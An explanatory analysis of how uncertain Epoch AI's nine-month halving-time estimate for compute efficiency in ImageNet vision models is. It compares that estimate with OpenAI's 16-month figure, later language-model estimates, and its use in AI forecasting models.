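Something similar could have happened in vision. If the inventions of the 2010s helped large networks most, OpenAI would find a slow rate at AlexNet's level and Epoch a faster one among larger models, and they could both be right. Epoch's formula has no term for a gain that depends on compute. Because training runs grew over the years, Epoch could have attributed part of such a gain to the passage of time. Epoch AI says that, for language models, statistical estimates tend to assume that gains don't depend on scale, and threshold comparisons have too few good data points to show whether they do.

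There are good reasons to treat the language-model study with caution. Epoch AI criticises its extrapolation from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to models of about 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and that their totals are sensitive to the slopes of the fitted curves. Most importantly, the experiments involved text, and neither LSTMs nor this transition played a part in OpenAI's ImageNet trend.

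There is much less evidence from vision. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature version of a modern vision Transformer performed poorly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network. They give this as a reason to study models at the sizes their designers intended.

OpenAI's data also hint that ResNet's advantage over GoogLeNet was greater at accuracies above AlexNet's. After Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy, it needed only about 8% less compute than GoogLeNet to reach that level. At full size, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.0% for GoogLeNet. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI did not report scaling GoogLeNet up in the same way.

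## How uncertain is the nine-month figure, and has later work narrowed it?

The 95% interval around Epoch's estimate runs from 4 to 25 months. The two ends differ by a factor of about six, but halvings compound. Over the seven years that OpenAI studied, the gap grows to a factor of about 200,000:

| Halving time | Halvings in seven years | Fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 | about 2 million-fold |
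| 9 months | 9.3 | about 650-fold |
| 16 months (OpenAI's figure) | 5.3 | about 38-fold |
| 25 months | 3.4 | about 10-fold |

The fast end cannot be right for AlexNet's task. A two-million-fold fall would leave enough compute to train EfficientNet-b0 on fewer than 200 images.

Erdil and Besiroglu call their estimate consistent with OpenAI's because 16 months lies inside their interval. They also conclude that progress was probably faster, which is compatible with the first claim. In a later forecasting model, Epoch AI gives the same estimate an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or halving times of about 15 to 5 months. OpenAI's figure falls just outside that range. If both intervals come from the same kind of bootstrap, between 2.5% and 10% of the resamples gave a halving time of 16 months or longer. That would be fairly good evidence of faster progress if the bootstrap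 captured the main sources of error, but the bootstrap leaves out several important ones.

### Why the interval is so wide

The halving time depends on the ratio of two uncertain coefficients, α_compute and α_Year. With α_compute at its best estimate of 0.154, lowering α_Year from 0.159 to 0.080 doubles the halving time from 8 months to 16. The lower value is well within the published interval for α_Year, 0.028 to 0.212. Varying only α_compute across its own interval gives halving times from 4 to 12 months.

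The uncertainty is also lopsided. The best estimate of α_Year is much closer to the top of its interval than to the bottom, which leaves more room for slower progress than for faster. If α_Year were at the bottom of its interval and α_compute were unchanged, the halving time would be 46 months. The published upper end for the halving time is 25 months, probably because resamples with a very low α_Year tended to have a low α_compute too. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the coefficients depend on each other, so the ends of their separate intervals can't simply be combined.

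Part of the uncertainty comes from fitting the formula to the data. The fitting program searches for the coefficients that best explain the data, and it often found several very different solutions that fit about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this to the size and quality of the dataset. In 2% to 5% of resamples, depending on the version of the formula, a different solution fit best and the coefficients changed sharply.

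Priors on the coefficients pull the fit mildly towards zero. Without them, the coefficients for training data took unrealistic values in about 5% of resamples. The priors are fairly loose; the one for α_Year has a standard deviation of 0.3, nearly twice the estimate. According to the main text, the priors were enough to remove the problem of competing solutions, but an appendix still lists that problem among the main challenges. It isn't clear how much the problem affects the final interval.

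The number of resamples also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu report using 100 for the coefficients. If they used the same number for the halving time, only two or three resamples lie beyond each end of its 95% interval.

Another result in the paper suggests that the ends of the halving-time interval are unstable. The yearly growth rate of effective compute, in logarithmic units, has a 95% interval of 24.60% to 215.18%. It comes from the same two coefficients as the halving time, so a single set of resamples should give matching intervals. But the growth interval converts to halving times of 3.9 to 34 months, while the reported halving-time interval is 3.55 to 25.4 months. The two intervals probably come from separate bootstrap runs, in which case the slow end moved by more than eight months between runs.

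### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap shows how much an estimate would vary with a different sample of models if the formula is right. It does not cover errors in the formula, which assumes, for example, a constant rate of progress. If progress sped up or slowed down, nine months is a kind of average over the period, weighted towards the later years, when most of the models appeared.

A more basic difficulty is separating the effect of algorithms from that of compute. In the discussion under Erdil and Besiroglu's post on the forum LessWrong, one of them confirmed that the estimate depends on differences in compute among models from the same year. In a simple regression on the year and the logarithm of compute, a correlation of 0.9 between the two would make the standard error of each coefficient about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation.

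The same author explained that the formula treats compute and algorithms as substitutes, so a better method can always make up for less compute. They assumed this rather than inferring it from the data. The two are probably complements to some degree, meaning that some methods help only with enough compute. The author expected this to matter mainly for unusual combinations, such as a very advanced method with very little compute. The dataset has too few such models to show how strong the effect is.

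The data on training images are thinner still. Even when designers used extra images, they mostly trained the model on a larger, more varied collection first and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, rather than adding more images of the same kind. Erdil and Besiroglu tried adding a term for how well training on one collection carries over to another, but it did not improve their model. The thin data mostly affect the estimate of data-augmenting progress, though an error there can also shift the compute coefficients because the formula multiplies the data and compute parts.

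ImageNet may exaggerate progress, because researchers can tune a network to it in ways that do not help elsewhere. The author called it "just a bad benchmark" for computer vision and said they chose it because newer, better tests had no results for older models. To support the criticism, the author cited experiments in which training networks to resist deliberately misleading images lowered their ImageNet accuracy but helped them on more varied tasks after further training. Tuning that raises the ImageNet score and little else would count as progress in both OpenAI's measurement and Epoch's, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But it limits how well either rate measures progress in computer vision as a whole.

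A commenter in the same discussion argued that algorithmic progress comes from spending compute on experiments, so it would slow down if compute stopped growing. Others replied that most such experiments are small, and that nobody clearly understands how the improvements come about. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, for language models, steady growth in compute may explain much of what earlier studies attributed to time. In either case, the nine-month figure describes a decade of rapidly growing compute and might not hold in a decade when compute grows at a different rate.

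### Selection bias

Another problem arises if developers choose how much compute to use based partly on how good their algorithm is. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes this argument about *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which, like the vision study, uses the calendar year as a stand-in for better methods. Taken literally, that approach implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. In practice some are ahead of others, and a laboratory can use small experiments to learn how good its methods are before it decides on the size of a large run.

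If laboratories with better methods also use more training data, their models do well for both reasons. The fit includes the amount of data but not the quality of each laboratory's methods, so it attributes too much of the improvement to data and too little to the year, which makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. If laboratories with better methods instead use less data, because they don't need as much to compete, progress looks faster than it was.

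For a simplified case in which data are the only input, Whitfill derives the size of the error:

estimated effect of data = true effect × (1 + covariance / V)

The covariance measures how closely the amount of data goes with the hidden quality of the algorithm. V is the variation in data (on a logarithmic scale) that remains after removing the trend over time. A small V makes the error larger, so an estimate based on little variation within each year is both noisy and more exposed to this bias. The error in the year's effect goes in the opposite direction, so both errors distort the rate of progress, which is the ratio of the two effects.

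Whitfill then ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and publication years from the language-model study. The true rate of progress was set at 45% a year, and each correlation between data and hidden quality was simulated 1,000 times:

| Correlation | Estimated yearly rate | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| None (true rate) | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

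The halving times are converted from Whitfill's rates, which are in logarithmic units, and they refer to the data needed rather than compute. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously because they depend on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody has measured. The simulation does show that a moderate correlation can double an estimated rate or cut it by more than half.

For language models, one comparison hints that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress may be too high. The coefficient for the effect of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but the language-model study estimated it at about 0.04. A coefficient that is too small would make algorithmic progress look too fast, by a factor of about nine if nothing else differed. Whitfill treats this only as a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and the language-model study attributes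 the discrepancy to the scale of its models.

Whitfill extends the general lesson to almost all estimates from observational data, and the vision study is clearly observational. The direction of the bias in that study is unknown. Well-funded laboratories may have had both the best methods and the most compute, in which case nine months is too slow. But a network trained with little compute may be worth publishing only if its method is unusually good, which would make nine months too fast. A bootstrap can't detect either problem, because every resample comes from the same selected set of papers.

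Whitfill prefers to address this problem with experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Hernandez and Brown did not randomise their retraining, but they avoided much of the problem by measuring directly how much compute each network needed.

### Later estimates

Most later work has measured language models or general-purpose AI systems. The closest in method is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Its central figure is similar to the vision estimate, and its interval is narrower. This agreement is weak independent support for the vision result because Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both studies and used the same general approach, so any bias in the method could affect both.

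*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, instead estimates algorithmic progress from the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper calculates how much of the growth in time horizons the growth in compute can explain and attributes the rest to algorithms, which gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. Unlike the earlier language-model estimate, this figure includes improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. However, the assumed effect of compute comes from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

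*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single capability scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. As a check, it also looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers only this kind of gain. Despite its title, its overall forecast for the following year is about 20-fold.

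| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
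| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Matching earlier capabilities | 20-fold | 2.8 months |

The newer estimates are faster, but they do not narrow the range. The 80% interval for the 20-fold figure is 2-fold to 200-fold a year, or halving times of about 12 months to 1.6 months. None of the four later studies measures progress on ImageNet again. They cover different tasks and, in most cases, more recent years, so it is unclear from them whether the vision estimate was too slow or progress was faster in those tasks and years.

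### How forecasters have used the figure

Epoch AI has also used the vision estimate to forecast much more general AI. Its Direct Approach model estimates when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Until July 2023 the model's rate of algorithmic progress came from a poll of Epoch's own researchers, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch then replaced the poll with the vision estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It seems not to have updated the published specification, which still lists a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.156. Those values reproduce the poll's interval almost exactly.

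Epoch's model multiplies the vision rate by a factor to account for the difference between computer vision and transformative AI, again based on an internal poll. The factor's median in the specification is about 0.66, which would lengthen a nine-month halving time to nearly 14 months. The model also caps the total gain, with a median cap of about five orders of magnitude. These adjustments are sensible, but they rest on judgement. Without them, the 80% interval for the vision rate implies a gain of anywhere from about 275-fold to more than 50 million-fold over ten years.

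*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects that Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on, cites progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for both vision and language. From this it infers about four orders of magnitude of progress since 2014, and it describes another four as more likely than not. Ten years of progress would come to about 1.4 orders of magnitude with a halving time of 25 months, or about 9 with a halving time of 4 months.

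In replies to Erdil and Besiroglu's LessWrong post, one participant advised against using point estimates of about one doubling a year to forecast AI timelines. One reason was that ImageNet gives researchers unusually quick feedback, since they can try an idea directly on the test they care about, so progress towards general AI would probably be slower. The participant noted that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had halved OpenAI's rate for this reason, and thought that some adjustment was warranted but that halving was not very principled.

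Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how much can depend on such a rate. The paper models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI both to take over research tasks quickly enough and to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. The efficiency condition holds if efficiency grows faster than research effort.

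To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages four rates, expressed as yearly growth in logarithmic units:

| Source of the rate | Rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running AI models, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training of language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Computer vision, from Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 | 1/6 |

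The average is 0.92, which happens to equal the vision rate. Dividing it by the growth rate of research effort, 0.86, gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold of one. Replacing nine months with OpenAI's 16 would lower the vision rate to 0.52 and the ratio to 0.99, just below the threshold. That change is tiny compared with the ratio's 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and Tadepalli does not treat the threshold as a precise test. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion.

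The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulated cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Even this may understate the uncertainty, because Tadepalli sets the spread of the pooled rate by averaging the spreads of the individual estimates, which leaves out how much those estimates disagree. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, and the scale-independent rate of 0.09 is far below it. The model's input is also meant to be the efficiency of running AI systems, whereas the vision figure measures the compute needed to train them. Tadepalli acknowledges this mismatch and gives the vision estimate a small weight.
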